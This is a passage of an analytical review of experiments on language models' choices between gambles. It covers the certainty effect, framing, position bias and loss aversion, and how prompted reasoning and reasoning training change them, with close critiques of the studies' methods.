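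The researchers then swapped the instruction data between the two models. Across 32 biases, models with the same base resembled one another more than models with the same instruction data did, so the researchers concluded that biases come mainly from pretraining. The evidence on the certainty effect alone is thin. After the swap, OLMo averaged −0.07 and T5 averaged 0.07, but individual runs of either model differed by more than that.

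Human feedback remains a plausible cause, but the evidence for it is indirect. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models six questions about preferences. Claude 2 gave mainly human-like answers to one question, Claude 3 Haiku to three and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four. Bini and colleagues conjecture that newer and larger models have more human-like preferences because they rely more on human feedback. They did not test this, and the models also differ in size, architecture and training data.

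### Models that received both halves of the problem

Itzhak and colleagues compared two large sets of prompts. Other researchers have given models the two halves of one classic problem and checked whether the models' preferences reversed between them. The results of these two-part tests differ, even in the direction of any reversal.

*A Simple Test of Expected Utility Theory with GPT* gave the Allais problem to text-davinci-003, the model with the highest certainty score above. The model violated the independence axiom, but in the opposite direction from people. In Allais's version, that means rejecting the sure $1 million in the first choice and then taking the safer 11% chance of $1 million in the second. A general attraction to certainty can't explain both this result and the model's certainty score of 0.67. The two experiments used different lotteries and prompts, and either difference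 could have affected the model's choices.

GPT-4 showed no reversal at all when Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz (2024), in *Decision-Making Paradoxes in Humans vs Machines*, gave it two classic pairs. One was the $4,000 and $3,000 problem. In the other, both options carry a 66% chance of the same prize, z:

- Gamble A adds a 33% chance of $2,500 and a 1% chance of nothing.
- Gamble B adds a 34% chance of $2,400.

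Both gambles are risky when z is zero, but gamble B pays $2,400 for certain when z is $2,400. In Kahneman and Tversky's data, 83% of people chose A when z was zero and 18% did when it was $2,400. GPT-4 chose A both times, although A's expected value is only $9 higher than B's. In the other problem, the share of people who chose the gamble for $4,000 fell from 65% to 20% when the alternative became certain, while GPT-4 chose that gamble in both versions.

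In all four replies, GPT-4 calculated the expected values before naming its choice. When one option was certain, it added that a risk-averse person might prefer that option, but still chose the gamble. Comparing these replies with GPT-4's score of 0.20 for direct answers cannot show whether reasoning removed the effect, because the two experiments used different releases of GPT-4 and different prompts, and Nobandegani and colleagues had no direct-answer condition. They also used the famous numbers and a temperature of 0, and four nearly deterministic choices are too few to estimate a reversal rate.

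Another problem in the same experiment suggests that the calculation kept GPT-4 consistent. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow balls in unknown proportions. GPT-4 preferred winning on red to winning on yellow, then preferred winning on yellow or black to winning on red or black. The first preference implies that red is more likely than yellow, and the second implies the reverse. GPT-4 had written out its reasoning both times, but here some options had no single expected value to calculate because the proportions were unknown.

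The most recent figures come from *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026). Zhang and Ma gave each model information about a survey respondent and asked it to answer as that person would. In the table, I assume the usual labels for the Allais problem, in which A is the sure $1 million and D is the 10% chance of $5 million. The last column is the share choosing the safer option in the first problem minus the share choosing it in the second.

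| Model | Sure $1 million | 10% chance of $5 million | Fall in safer choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | 95.7% | 94.2% | 90 points |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.0% | 59.2% | 58 points |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 91.2% | 44.7% | 36 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74.3% | 5.2% | −21 points |

On that reading, the oldest DeepSeek model reverses its choices almost completely in the same direction as people, while gpt-oss-120b shifts in the opposite direction. None of the DeepSeek models reproduced the human framing effect, so their Allais pattern is more consistent with translating the options into a common form than with calculating expected values.

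These percentages are poor evidence about the models' own preferences, because a twin that gives the Allais answers may be imitating its respondent accurately. They also do not isolate the effect of reasoning, because gpt-oss-120b differs from the DeepSeek models in many ways besides being reasoning-trained.

### What a test of reasoning would need to compare

None of these Allais and common-ratio experiments compares the same model with and without reasoning. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests the independence axiom on reasoning models, and its results appear later, with the comparisons of thinking modes.

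*llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports a related experiment in which four models chose between two gambles and also put a value on each. The models often chose the safer gamble but valued the riskier one more highly. The average rate of inconsistency was 48.4% at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. Because both tasks used the same gambles, this inconsistency doesn't measure the certainty effect.

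A valid test of the certainty effect would give one model many newly written pairs of choices, one with a sure option and one without. The model would see the two choices in separate conversations, with reasoning on and off. Reasoning would weaken the effect if it reduced the drop in safer choices when the sure option is removed. The test should report how often the model chose the safer option in each choice, because the drop also disappears if the model always gambles or always plays safe.

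The test would also need to repeat identical questions to measure how often the model changes its answer anyway. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025), in *Ever Since Allais*, found that most people's departures from independence were small compared with their violations of more basic requirements, such as transitive preferences. If reasoning merely made a model's answers steadier, its reversal rate could fall without any change in how it values certainty. An intermediate pair, such as a 50% chance of $3,000 against a 40% chance of $4,000, would help to separate random mistakes from a certainty effect. Neither option is certain, but both chances are twice those in the usual control. In the example with random mistakes above, the share choosing the $3,000 option falls gradually across the three versions, from 89% to 74% to 63%, whereas a strong certainty effect would produce most of the fall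 at the first step.

Some pairs should have equal expected values, such as $3,000 for certain against an 80% chance of $3,750, and a 25% chance of $3,000 against a 20% chance of $3,750. As in the disease problem, calculating expected values doesn't favor either option. If a model reverses on these pairs but not on the usual ones, the certainty effect remains, and the calculation overrides it only when one option has the higher expected value.

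## Prompts that tell a model to reason or to be rational

Asking an ordinary chat model to reason before choosing tends to make its choices more decisive, but there is little sign that reasoning makes them less dependent on how the problem is presented. In one 2026 comparison, chain-of-thought prompting made three of four models much more likely to pick the first option.

### Reasoning and the order of the options

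Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, offered models pairs of investment portfolios. One portfolio might have an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and the other 12% and 20%. The standard deviation measures how much the return varies around its average. To get direct answers, the researchers ended the prompt with "I choose Option", so the next token was the model's choice.

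Before it writes a token, a language model gives every possible token a score, called a logit. At a temperature of 1, the odds of A over B are e raised to the difference between their logits. Buchanan and Foster describe that difference as

logit(A) − logit(B) = α + κ × (V_A − V_B), where V = μ − β × (μ² + σ²).

V is the value the model assigns to a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent. β measures risk aversion, and when it is zero, V depends only on the expected return. κ measures how strongly a difference in value affects the choice, so a higher κ makes choices more deterministic. α is the advantage option A gets from being listed first.

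Buchanan and Foster asked each question twice, swapping the portfolios' positions the second time, to separate α from the portfolios' values. The swap reverses the sign of the difference in value, so the average of the two logit differences is α.

They then told four models to explain their reasoning before choosing. Each cell of the table gives the estimate for direct answers, then the estimate with reasoning. α determines the chance of choosing A when both portfolios have the same value.

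| Model | Position bias (α) | Chance of choosing A at equal value | κ | Risk aversion (β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.172 → 2.628 | 54% → 93% | 0.039 → 0.182 | 0.0091 → 0.0050 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.384 → 1.520 | 59% → 82% | 0.098 → 0.237 | 0.0114 → 0.0065 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.717 → 2.134 | 67% → 89% | 0.249 → 0.260 | 0.0079 → 0.0097 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.305 → −1.141 | 58% → 24% | 0.311 → 0.608 | 0.0031 → 0.0039 |

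For the two portfolios above, the estimates imply that Llama, answering directly, would choose the 12% portfolio 57% of the time when it comes first and 49% when it comes second. After reasoning, the figures would be 97% and 15%. These are predictions from the fitted formula, not observed choices, and α is an average over many pairs.

κ also rose, but position bias grew faster in Llama, Ministral and Gemma, so reasoning did more in those models than magnify every influence on the choice equally. Dividing α by κ gives the bias in the units of V, where one unit is worth a percentage point of return before the penalty for risk. By that measure, the advantage of coming first grew from 4.5 to 14.4 points in Llama, from 3.9 to 6.4 in Ministral and from 2.9 to 8.2 in Gemma.

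Qwen's switch from favouring the first option to favouring the second is less convincing, because a different set of questions can reverse its bias without any reasoning. When Buchanan and Foster drew the portfolio pairs at random instead of selecting them for statistical efficiency, Qwen's α for direct answers averaged −0.987. For the other three models, α was almost the same with random pairs as with selected ones.

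Buchanan and Foster report the estimates with reasoning in an appendix, without standard errors or the number of pieces of reasoning each model wrote per question. They suggest that the written reasoning may rationalise the preference for a position or make the answer depend on how the text happens to begin, but they tested neither idea.

Position matters most when the options are close in value. In direct answers from seven open models, position decided none of the choices in which one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. It decided 14% of the choices that traded return against risk, and 42% of the choices in which the portfolios had equal value under the fitted formula. The options in the disease problem also have equal expected value, so a change in position bias could easily distort a framing experiment that always lists the safe programme first.

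Reasoning had no consistent effect on risk aversion (β), which fell in Llama and Ministral and rose in Gemma and Qwen. The falls were no larger than the changes that rewording the question can produce. Across three wordings without reasoning, β ranged from 0.0002 to 0.0091 in Llama and from 0.0043 to 0.0114 in Ministral. With reasoning, β stayed above zero in all four models, meaning that they still gave up some return to avoid risk, even though the prompt made it easy to choose by expected value by stating each portfolio's expected return.

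### The same final wealth, described as a gain or a loss

Other researchers have tried telling models to be rational instead of telling them to reason. Bini and colleagues tested this on their twelve models, which date from 2022 to 2024. Three of the six questions about preferences come from prospect theory, and one of the three is a framing test built like Tversky and Kahneman's $300 and $500 problem:

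- In scenario A, the model has received $1,000 and chooses between an even chance of winning another $1,000 and a sure gain of $500.
- In scenario B, it has received $2,000 and chooses between an even chance of losing $1,000 and a sure loss of $500.

With the initial sum included, the sure option leaves $1,500 in both scenarios, and the gamble leaves either $1,000 or $2,000 with equal probability. Most people take the sure gain in the first scenario and gamble in the second. Bini and colleagues call this pattern human-like and count only choosing the sure option both times as rational. Gambling both times is also consistent and has the same expected value of $1,500, but they classify it as "other".

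The second question, about loss aversion, comes from an example in a 2003 survey by Nicholas Barberis and Richard Thaler. The third, about how people weight small probabilities, uses a pair of problems from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper. Each model answered each question 100 times at a temperature of 0.5. The table gives the share of rational answers, then the share of human-like ones, for the largest recent model from each company.

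| Question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 or $2,000 received | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 100% / 0% |
| Loss aversion | 100% / 0% | 34% / 66% | 12% / 88% | 100% / 0% |
| Probability weighting | 92% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 28% / 0% |

GPT-4 showed the framing effect every time but never gave the loss-averse answer. If it had translated both scenarios into final wealth, the framing effect should have been the first to disappear. Its answers fit a preference for the higher expected value better, provided that the loss-aversion gamble was favourable, as such gambles usually are. That preference would lead it to accept the gamble, but the options in the framing problem have equal expected values, so the wording could affect its choice.

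Across all six preference questions, newer and larger models gave fewer rational answers. The newer large models were about 23 percentage points less likely to answer rationally than their predecessors and 27 points more likely to give the human-like answer. Large models were about 33 points less likely to answer rationally than smaller ones of the same generation. They were also about 22 points more likely to give the human-like answer, but that difference was not statistically significant. On ten questions about beliefs, such as how far to trust a small sample, newer and larger models gave more rational answers, so greater capability doesn't explain the human-like preferences by itself. With only six preference questions, though, one or two could account for the pattern, and the models are too old to show whether it holds for current ones.

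### Telling a model to be a rational investor

Bini and colleagues added a sentence to the start of the prompt telling the model to answer as a rational investor would, by following expected utility theory. This raised the share of rational answers to the preference questions by 4.3 percentage points on average. Telling the model to answer as a real-world retail investor lowered the share by 3.9 points. Both changes are small, given that the large models often gave human-like answers more than half the time.

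The researchers then added a four-step procedure to the rational-investor sentence. The model had to list the possible levels of final wealth, work out the utility of each, multiply each utility by its probability and add the results. The first step alone should remove the framing effect, because the $1,000 and $2,000 scenarios produce identical lists. But the model gave rational answers to the three prospect-theory questions about 10 percentage points less often than with the sentence alone, though this difference could be due to chance.

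The answer format may explain why the procedure didn't help. The basic prompt, as printed, requires the model to fill in fixed fields, starting with its choice, then a confidence score and an explanation of under 50 words. It also forbids notes outside those fields. If the researchers kept this format, the model had to commit to a choice before writing any of the steps. The result would then be little evidence of whether the procedure helps when a model works through it before answering.

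Another prompt summarized prospect theory, including the certainty effect, loss aversion and the other human tendencies, and told the model to avoid these mistakes. Compared with the rational-investor sentence alone, it lowered rational answers by about 29 points and raised human-like ones by about 20. Bini and colleagues suggest that the extra information overloaded the models. But the summary also described the human answers in detail, which may have prompted the models to repeat them. In Bose's experiment with gpt-oss-120B, just naming the psychological effect produced a large framing effect where there had been almost none.

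Prompts against bias may work better on some biases than on others. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared prompts meant to counter a bias with prompts meant to encourage it, using three conversational models. The prompts against bias made choices on opinion questions 40.5% less dependent on the order of the answers, but lowered accuracy by 4.4% on judgement problems, such as those that require ignoring an irrelevant number. The tests don't include choices between gambles, and they don't show how much prompts against bias improve on an ordinary prompt, because the comparison was with prompts that encouraged the bias.

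### When a model labels its own reasoning

Bini and colleagues also asked each model to label its reasoning as type A (more intuitive) or type B (more analytical and based on calculation). Answers labelled analytical were about 40 percentage points more likely to be rational. The rational-investor sentence made the analytical label 11 points more common, and the retail-investor sentence made it 8 points less common. Controlling for the label and the model's stated confidence reduced the effect of the rational-investor sentence from 4.3 points to 0.1. The researchers take this as evidence that the instruction works partly by changing how the model reasons.

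The label can't show that, because the required format puts it last, after the model's choice and explanation. It may only describe an answer that looks analytical. The instruction could also affect the label directly, since a model told that it is a rational investor using expected utility may call its reasoning analytical however it reached the choice.

Some of the 40-point difference may come from the questions, because the statistical analysis allows for differences between models but not between questions. Some questions might lead to arithmetic and rational answers from most models, while others lead to quick reactions and humanlike answers. The label would then predict rational answers even if it were unrelated to how a model reasons about any particular question. A stronger test would use the same questions in every run, requiring the model to write a calculation before its choice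 in some runs and forbidding it in others.

### Attempts to change GPT-4's loss aversion

An older experiment did ask for reasoning about gains and losses. In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) showed models a gamble and seven sure amounts, and asked them to accept or reject each amount in place of the gamble. The point where the answers change gives the gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount the model treats as equally good. Of nine models, only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo changed their answers consistently enough to analyse. The researchers fitted Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formulas to each model's certainty equivalents.

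With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were both less loss-averse than people. For gains, they were also less risk-averse than people and weighted probabilities almost exactly as stated. For losses, GPT-4 Turbo sought risk, as people do, but GPT-4 avoided it.

Ross and colleagues then tried several prompts on GPT-4, with ten answers for each of 56 settings:

- Direct instructions, such as not to be risk-averse or loss-averse, barely changed its choices about gains. For losses, the curve sometimes moved in the opposite direction from the one intended.
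- Prompted chain-of-thought, with no worked example, did not make GPT-4 substantially more rational.
- One worked example made it more risk-averse or loss-averse when the example illustrated that behaviour.
- Two examples, one about a gain and one about a loss, had a weaker effect or none, because GPT-4 confused them.

The chain-of-thought result may partly reflect how little there was left to calculate, since the printed prompt for the ordinary condition already gives the gamble's expected value. GPT-4 was also close to the rational benchmark for gains, so it had little room to improve there. The success of a single example shows that GPT-4 could imitate a pattern of choices, which is different from reasoning its way to a standard of rationality.

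It is also unclear how much these prompts changed loss aversion (λ), because the published graphs of the prompting tests show changes in whole value curves, without a separate figure for λ under each prompt. Only gambles that mix gains with losses can reveal the extra weight on losses. When a model chooses between a sure loss and a gamble with only losses, λ multiplies the value of both options equally and cancels out. Accepting the sure loss to avoid a possibly larger one therefore shows risk aversion among losses. Ross and colleagues, however, write that loss aversion is usually inferred from losses, and they illustrate it with a gamble that has only losses.

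Giving GPT-4 a role had inconsistent effects. It became less loss-averse when it answered as a teenager and, to a lesser extent, as a senior citizen. Its risk aversion didn't change in either role. When it gave advice instead, it recommended less loss aversion to senior citizens than to teenagers or middle-aged people. A role instruction may therefore change which kind of person the model imitates without making its choices more rational.

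### Prompted reasoning on the disease problem

*Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* shows that chatbots can explain their answers at length and still answer the disease problem inconsistently. It doesn't show whether reasoning weakened the framing effect, because it had no condition without an explanation and reports only one choice per wording. The options in Bini and colleagues' $1,000 and $2,000 problem also have equal expected values, but the models in that test chose before they explained.

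Six chat models answered Chandramouli and Gernand's scenarios with only a letter. A fair comparison could have the same models reason before answering the same scenarios. Each wording would need to appear equally often with each option order. Otherwise, a stronger preference for the first option could look like caution under both wordings and hide a framing effect.

The rise in κ can also change the gap between the results for gain and loss wording, even if wording matters no more than before relative to the other influences on the choice. Suppose a model takes the safe option 60% of the time under gain wording and 40% under loss wording. If reasoning doubles every difference between logits, as it roughly doubled κ in Qwen, those shares become 69% and 31%, and the gap grows from 20 points to 38. If the model already strongly favours one option under both wordings, greater decisiveness instead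 pushes both shares towards 100% and closes the gap. Comparing percentages alone could therefore suggest that reasoning removed or created a framing effect when it only made the model more decisive.

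## Twenty models choosing between lotteries

Prompts to reason did little to steady the chat models' choices, but models trained to reason behave differently. Ge and colleagues gave 20 models the same lotteries. Those trained to reason chose much as an expected-value maximiser would, whichever option came first and whether the amounts were wins or losses, while the conversational models did not. However, the experiment uses only three pairs of lotteries, and these can't show which of the human effects the reasoning removes.

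### The three pairs

| Pair | Option A | Option B | Expected value, A / B | Higher for gains | Higher for losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33.00 / 32.64 | A | B |
| 2 | 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 / 3,500 | A | B |
| 3 | 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 / 0.80 | B | A |

In the loss version, every win becomes a loss of the same size. Pair 2 becomes a choice between an 80% chance of losing 5,000 and a sure loss of 3,500. This switches which option has the higher expected value in every pair, as shown in the last two columns.

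Ge and colleagues wrote new lotteries to avoid memorised answers, but the first pair is Kahneman and Tversky's classic choice between a 33% chance of 2,500 and a 34% chance of 2,400, with both prizes divided by 25.

None of the pairs has the matching pair needed to reveal an Allais reversal. Pair 1 would need a version in which both options also carry a 66% chance of 96, which makes option B a sure 96. Pair 2 would need a 20% chance of 5,000 against a 25% chance of 3,500, and pair 3 a 50% chance of 7 against a sure 4. If a model takes the gamble for 5,000 in pair 2, that choice does limit how strong its certainty effect can be. The gamble's expected value is 14% above the sure amount, so a model that otherwise chose by expected value could give certainty up to 14% extra weight and still gamble.

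Each question appeared with the options in both orders and with each of three instructions about explaining the choice. The lotteries were presented either as stated probabilities or as histories, which are lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs drawn at random from the same odds. Each model answered 36 questions with stated probabilities and 288 with histories, ten times each, at a temperature of 1.

Seven of the 20 models are commercial: Claude Haiku 4.5, two from DeepSeek (R1 and Chat), two from Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash) and two from OpenAI (GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1). Another seven are open models from the Qwen and Olmo families, and the other six are intermediate training stages of the Olmo models. For comparison, 360 people in the United States answered six questions each. Ge and colleagues treat the group as a single chooser, so the "human" answer to a question is the share of people who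 picked a given lottery.

### What frame consistency measures

To compare the gain and loss versions, Ge and colleagues calculate

frame consistency = 1 − average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|,

where p is the share of answers that choose a given lottery. Suppose a model takes the 80% chance of winning 5,000 in nine answers out of ten, and the 80% chance of losing 5,000 in three out of ten. Then p(gain) is 0.9 and 1 − p(loss) is 0.7. The gap is 0.2, so the model scores 0.8 on this pair.

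Despite its name, the score belongs to a reflection test, and an expected-value maximiser gets a perfect 1 on all three pairs.

Other choosers also get a perfect score of 1. Someone with the median parameters that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 would prefer the sure 3,500 and the 10% chance of 7 for gains. For losses, they would prefer the 80% chance of losing 5,000 and the 20% chance of losing 4. They depart from expected value in four of the six questions, but score 1 because their preferences reverse between gains and losses every time. Someone who tosses a coin also scores 1, because p is 0.5 for both gains and losses.

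This may explain why switching between gain and loss versions changed people's choices much less than it changed those of conversational models, a result that surprised Ge and colleagues. The formula they fitted to the human choices implies that people split about evenly on the loss questions. If half the people choose a lottery when it involves losses, the share choosing it can't differ by more than 0.5 between the two versions, and the difference is small if people also split about evenly on the gain questions.

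The score can also be too low for reasons unrelated to gains and losses. If the order stays the same, a model that always picks the first option chooses the same lottery in both versions and scores 0. Averaging over the two orders first wouldn't help, because the same model would then choose each lottery half the time and score 1. Conversational models are sensitive to order, which may partly explain their low frame consistency.

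### Two clusters

For each pair of choosers, Ge and colleagues calculated the correlation between their values of p across all the questions. The three commercial reasoning-trained models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with an expected-value maximiser. The four conversational models all had correlations below 0.5 with it.

The human answers correlated at only 0.14 with expected value. Ge and colleagues think this is probably because the study used lotteries selected because people tend to depart from expected value on them. No commercial model closely matched the human answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest correlation with them, at 0.42, and the reasoning-trained models were further from people than the conversational ones.

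Models in the same cluster mostly agreed with one another, with correlations above 0.8 and often around 0.9 or higher, while correlations between clusters were typically 0.6 or less. The open models divided in the same way. Ge and colleagues also tried small changes to the prompt's opening words on eight of the models, and the difference remained. The classification of Gemini 2.5 Flash as a conversational model is less certain than the others, because users can switch its thinking mode on or off and its cluster may depend on that setting.

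With so few lotteries, one or two questions can cause a large difference in correlation. For a model that never changes its answer to a question, one departure from expected value across the six questions with stated probabilities lowers its correlation with the maximiser from 1 to 0.71. Two departures lower it to 0.45 or less.

A model that ignored the probabilities and always picked the largest prize or the smallest possible loss would still match expected value in pairs 1 and 2, for both gains and losses, and would have a correlation of 0.33. Only pair 3 distinguishes this rule from calculating expected value. The reasoning-trained models with correlations near 1 must also get pair 3 right, so the rule can't explain their choices, but it could explain those of some conversational models.

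### Unsteady or just sensitive to position?

Ge and colleagues also fitted a version of prospect theory to each model's choices. It has one parameter for the curvature of the value function (σ), one for probability weighting (γ), and two for how strongly a difference in value affects the choice, one for gains and one for losses. I call these last two κ because they play the same role as κ in Buchanan and Foster's formula. The fit allowed κ to be as high as 1,000, a value at which choices are almost deterministic.

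When probabilities were stated, most of the reasoning-trained and conversational models had similar curvature and weighting. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-Chat had the same curvature (σ = 0.86) and nearly the same weighting (γ = 0.81 and 0.82). The main difference was in κ, which was 832 for gains and 711 for losses in DeepSeek-R1, compared with 181 and 149 in DeepSeek-Chat.

On this evidence, the conversational models seem less consistent in their attitude to risk rather than more human. But Ge and colleagues also measured how often a model repeated its most common answer to the same question, and by that measure all the models were fairly decisive. Position bias would explain both results. The fitted formula has no term for position, so a model that reliably picks the first option looks indecisive about the lotteries, even though it answers the same prompt the same way every time.

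The reasoning-trained models were nearly unaffected by order. Buchanan and Foster found that prompted reasoning increased position bias in three of four small chat models. Training a model to reason may therefore have the opposite effect on position bias from prompting it to reason. However, the two experiments used different models and different kinds of options, and neither compared training with prompting in the same model.

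### Asking for an explanation

Most conversational models moved closer to expected value when they had to explain their choice in one sentence. Asking for a brief mathematical explanation instead often undid part of this improvement. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the main exception, since both kinds of explanation moved it away from expected value.

The reasoning-trained models did not respond in a uniform way:

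- GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Qwen2.5-Math-7B hardly changed.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the same pattern as the conversational models.
- Qwen3-30B-Thinking and Olmo-3-32B-Think changed only when the prompt asked for mathematics.

Ge and colleagues suggest that a mathematical explanation may make conversational models wordier without making them more rational, because they lack the training to use it. Another possible explanation is that the instructions mention the choice first, so a model that follows them literally writes its calculation too late to affect the choice. If some replies began with the calculation and others with the choice, the average would mix two different treatments. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate explaining before a choice from explaining after it.

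In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models reason before answering. The 15 OpenAI models they tested ranged from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, with up to three sizes per generation. Each model chose between an even chance of 20 tokens (an invented currency) or nothing and a sure amount of between 5 and 15 tokens. The researchers left the models' thinking modes off, so any reasoning appeared in the reply.

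Early-generation models came closer to risk neutrality when they wrote their reasoning first than when they gave only an answer. They also came closer when all eleven sure amounts appeared in one prompt instead of in separate ones. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that both conditions make it easier to calculate the gamble's expected value and compare it with the sure amount. But Buchanan and Foster found that reasoning had no consistent effect on risk aversion. Their portfolios included the expected return, so the models had less to work out.

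The newest of these models are close to risk neutral on average, which leaves little room for reasoned and direct answers to differ. Among the full-size models, the average certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens in GPT-4.1 to 9.29 in GPT-5.1 and 9.49 in GPT-5.6. The gamble's expected value is 10, but the sure amounts increase in whole tokens, so a model that gambles against 9 and accepts a sure 10 gets an estimate of about 9.5. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore count 9.49 as perfect risk neutrality. GPT-5.6 reached it with its thinking mode off, averaged over prompts that asked for reasoning and prompts that did not. It may have learned in training to do the expected-value calculation, or to give its usual result, when answering directly.

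### Lotteries shown as past payoffs

The same choice is harder when a model sees a history of 100 payoffs instead of stated probabilities, because it has to count or average the payoffs rather than just multiply two numbers for each option.

Every commercial model followed expected value less closely when given payoff histories. The shift was moderate for the three reasoning-trained models, though largest in Gemini 2.5 Pro, and very large for the conversational models. Many models did better with 100 payoffs than with 20, so the length of the text probably wasn't the problem. Among the open models, even the reasoning-trained ones mostly moved far from expected value. The larger open models shifted more than the smaller ones but still stayed closer to expected value.

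People moved in the other direction, choosing closer to expected value when they saw histories. That complicates the finding that histories make models more human-like. Ge and colleagues attribute the reasoning-trained models' closer resemblance to people mainly to the change in people's answers.

Chance also makes the histories hard to score. In a 20-payoff history of pair 1, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 15, while the true difference is only 0.36, so the lottery with the higher expected value will have the lower average in nearly half of such histories. In those histories, a benchmark based on the underlying odds would mark a model wrong for averaging the payoffs correctly, so the fair benchmark is the average of the payoffs the model saw.

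In slides on the experiment, Ge and colleagues warn that tests using only explicit probabilities may overstate how rational models are. The forum post *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* advises developers to test a model's choices, prices and rankings together, and not to rely on the highest reasoning settings as their only safeguard.

### What does the training change?

The open models allow closer comparisons, because each family includes both conversational and reasoning-trained versions. The table gives κ with stated probabilities.

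| Model | κ for gains | κ for losses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 57 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,000 | 403 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 56 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 726 | 1,000 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 215 | 121 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1,000 | 1,000 |

All three reasoning-trained models have much higher values than their conversational counterparts. The two conversational Qwen models are close to random on losses, like the pooled human answers. The models in each pair have the same number of parameters, so size can't explain these differences. Ge and colleagues conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is the key factor.

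The comparisons support an effect of training, but calling the training "mathematical" may be too specific. Qwen2.5-Math-7B specialises in mathematics, while the Thinking and Think models also learn to write long reasoning before they answer. These pairs therefore do not show whether a model becomes more consistent because it is better at arithmetic or because it has learned to work through a problem first.

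The Olmo checkpoints give some idea of when the difference appears. The base model is trained further in three stages. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to imitate example answers, preference training teaches it to favour the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning then rewards good results. The Allen Institute for AI's technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes the first stage for the Think models as teaching the base model to write explicit reasoning that supports accurate answers.

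With stated probabilities, the two 7B models already differed after supervised fine-tuning. κ was then 1,000 for gains and 509 for losses in the Think version, compared with 309 and 130 in the Instruct version. Later training stages changed little. Ge and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning may be the main source of the difference. *Olmo 3* reports a similar pattern in mathematics. The 7B Think model scored 94.4 on the MATH problem set after supervised fine-tuning, 92.4 after preference training and 95.1 at the end.

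The results with histories are less clear-cut. Preference training may have helped both Think models when they had to work out the odds themselves. Between supervised fine-tuning and the end of preference training, κ rose from 22 to 1,000 for gains and from 11 to 824 for losses in the 7B model. In the 32B model, it rose from 418 to 1,000 for gains and from 355 to 563 for losses. Ge and colleagues see no systematic effect of the later stages, and the final stage shows none.

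The Olmo pair also isn't a simple comparison of a model with and without reasoning training. Both versions come from the same base model, but the Instruct version's fine-tuning started from a copy of the Think version that had been through supervised fine-tuning. The Instruct version had therefore already received the first stage of reasoning training, and its choices became less consistent when it was tuned further as a chat model.

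Past reasoning training is therefore not enough to keep a model's choices close to expected value. The later chat training may have overwritten what the model had learned, or the model may still be able to do the calculation but no longer write it out before choosing. Making the Instruct version reason first, and the Think version answer without reasoning, would help distinguish these explanations.

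### What the fitted parameters can't show

The experiment cannot measure loss aversion, because no lottery combines a possible gain with a possible loss. In the standard version of the fitted formula, the probability of choosing A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−κ × (u(A) − u(B)))).

When a lottery involves only losses, its value is u = −λ × w(p) × |x|^σ, where x is the possible loss and w(p) is the decision weight for its probability. λ multiplies the values of both options, so the formula becomes

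P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(κλ × (w(p_A) × |x_A|^σ − w(p_B) × |x_B|^σ))).

κ and λ affect choices between losses only through their product, κλ. A loss-averse model with κ = 10 and λ = 2 therefore makes the same choices between losses as a model with κ = 20 and λ = 1, which is not loss-averse.

The gain questions can provide a separate estimate of κ because they do not involve λ. Dividing κλ by that estimate gives λ only if the model is equally decisive about gains and losses. The main version of the formula drops this assumption and fits separate κ values for gains and losses. Ge and colleagues treat the ratio of the two as a stand-in for loss aversion. In GPT-4.1, κ is 205 for gains and 0.01 for losses, which would make λ about 0.00005. This more plausibly reflects inconsistent answers to the loss questions than near-indifference to losses.

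When a model's choices are nearly deterministic, even the product is hard to estimate, because any large enough value predicts the same answers. The standard formula gives a λ of 1,000 for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 but 0.57 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the three models make very similar choices.

The same problem affects the other parameters. With GPT-5.1's σ of 0.87 and γ of 0.81, the formula favours the option with the higher expected value in all six questions. It does the same with Olmo-3-7B-Think's 1.33 and 1.16, and with both parameters at 1, which describes a risk-neutral chooser. Yet GPT-5.1's values would mean that it is cautious about gains and overweights small probabilities, and Olmo-3-7B-Think's would mean the opposite on both counts. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.1's σ runs from 1.28 to 1.35, which doesn't contain the estimate of 0.87. Ge and colleagues advise readers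 to rely on qualitative comparisons instead of precise values.

Ge and colleagues resampled the answers 1,000 times, and the division into two clusters held with p < 0.001. Resampling accounts for chance in the models' replies, but not for the choice of lotteries. Three other pairs might have produced a smaller difference, or shown a reasoning-trained model departing from expected value. The researchers list more lotteries as future work in their slides.

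### Other lotteries and newer models

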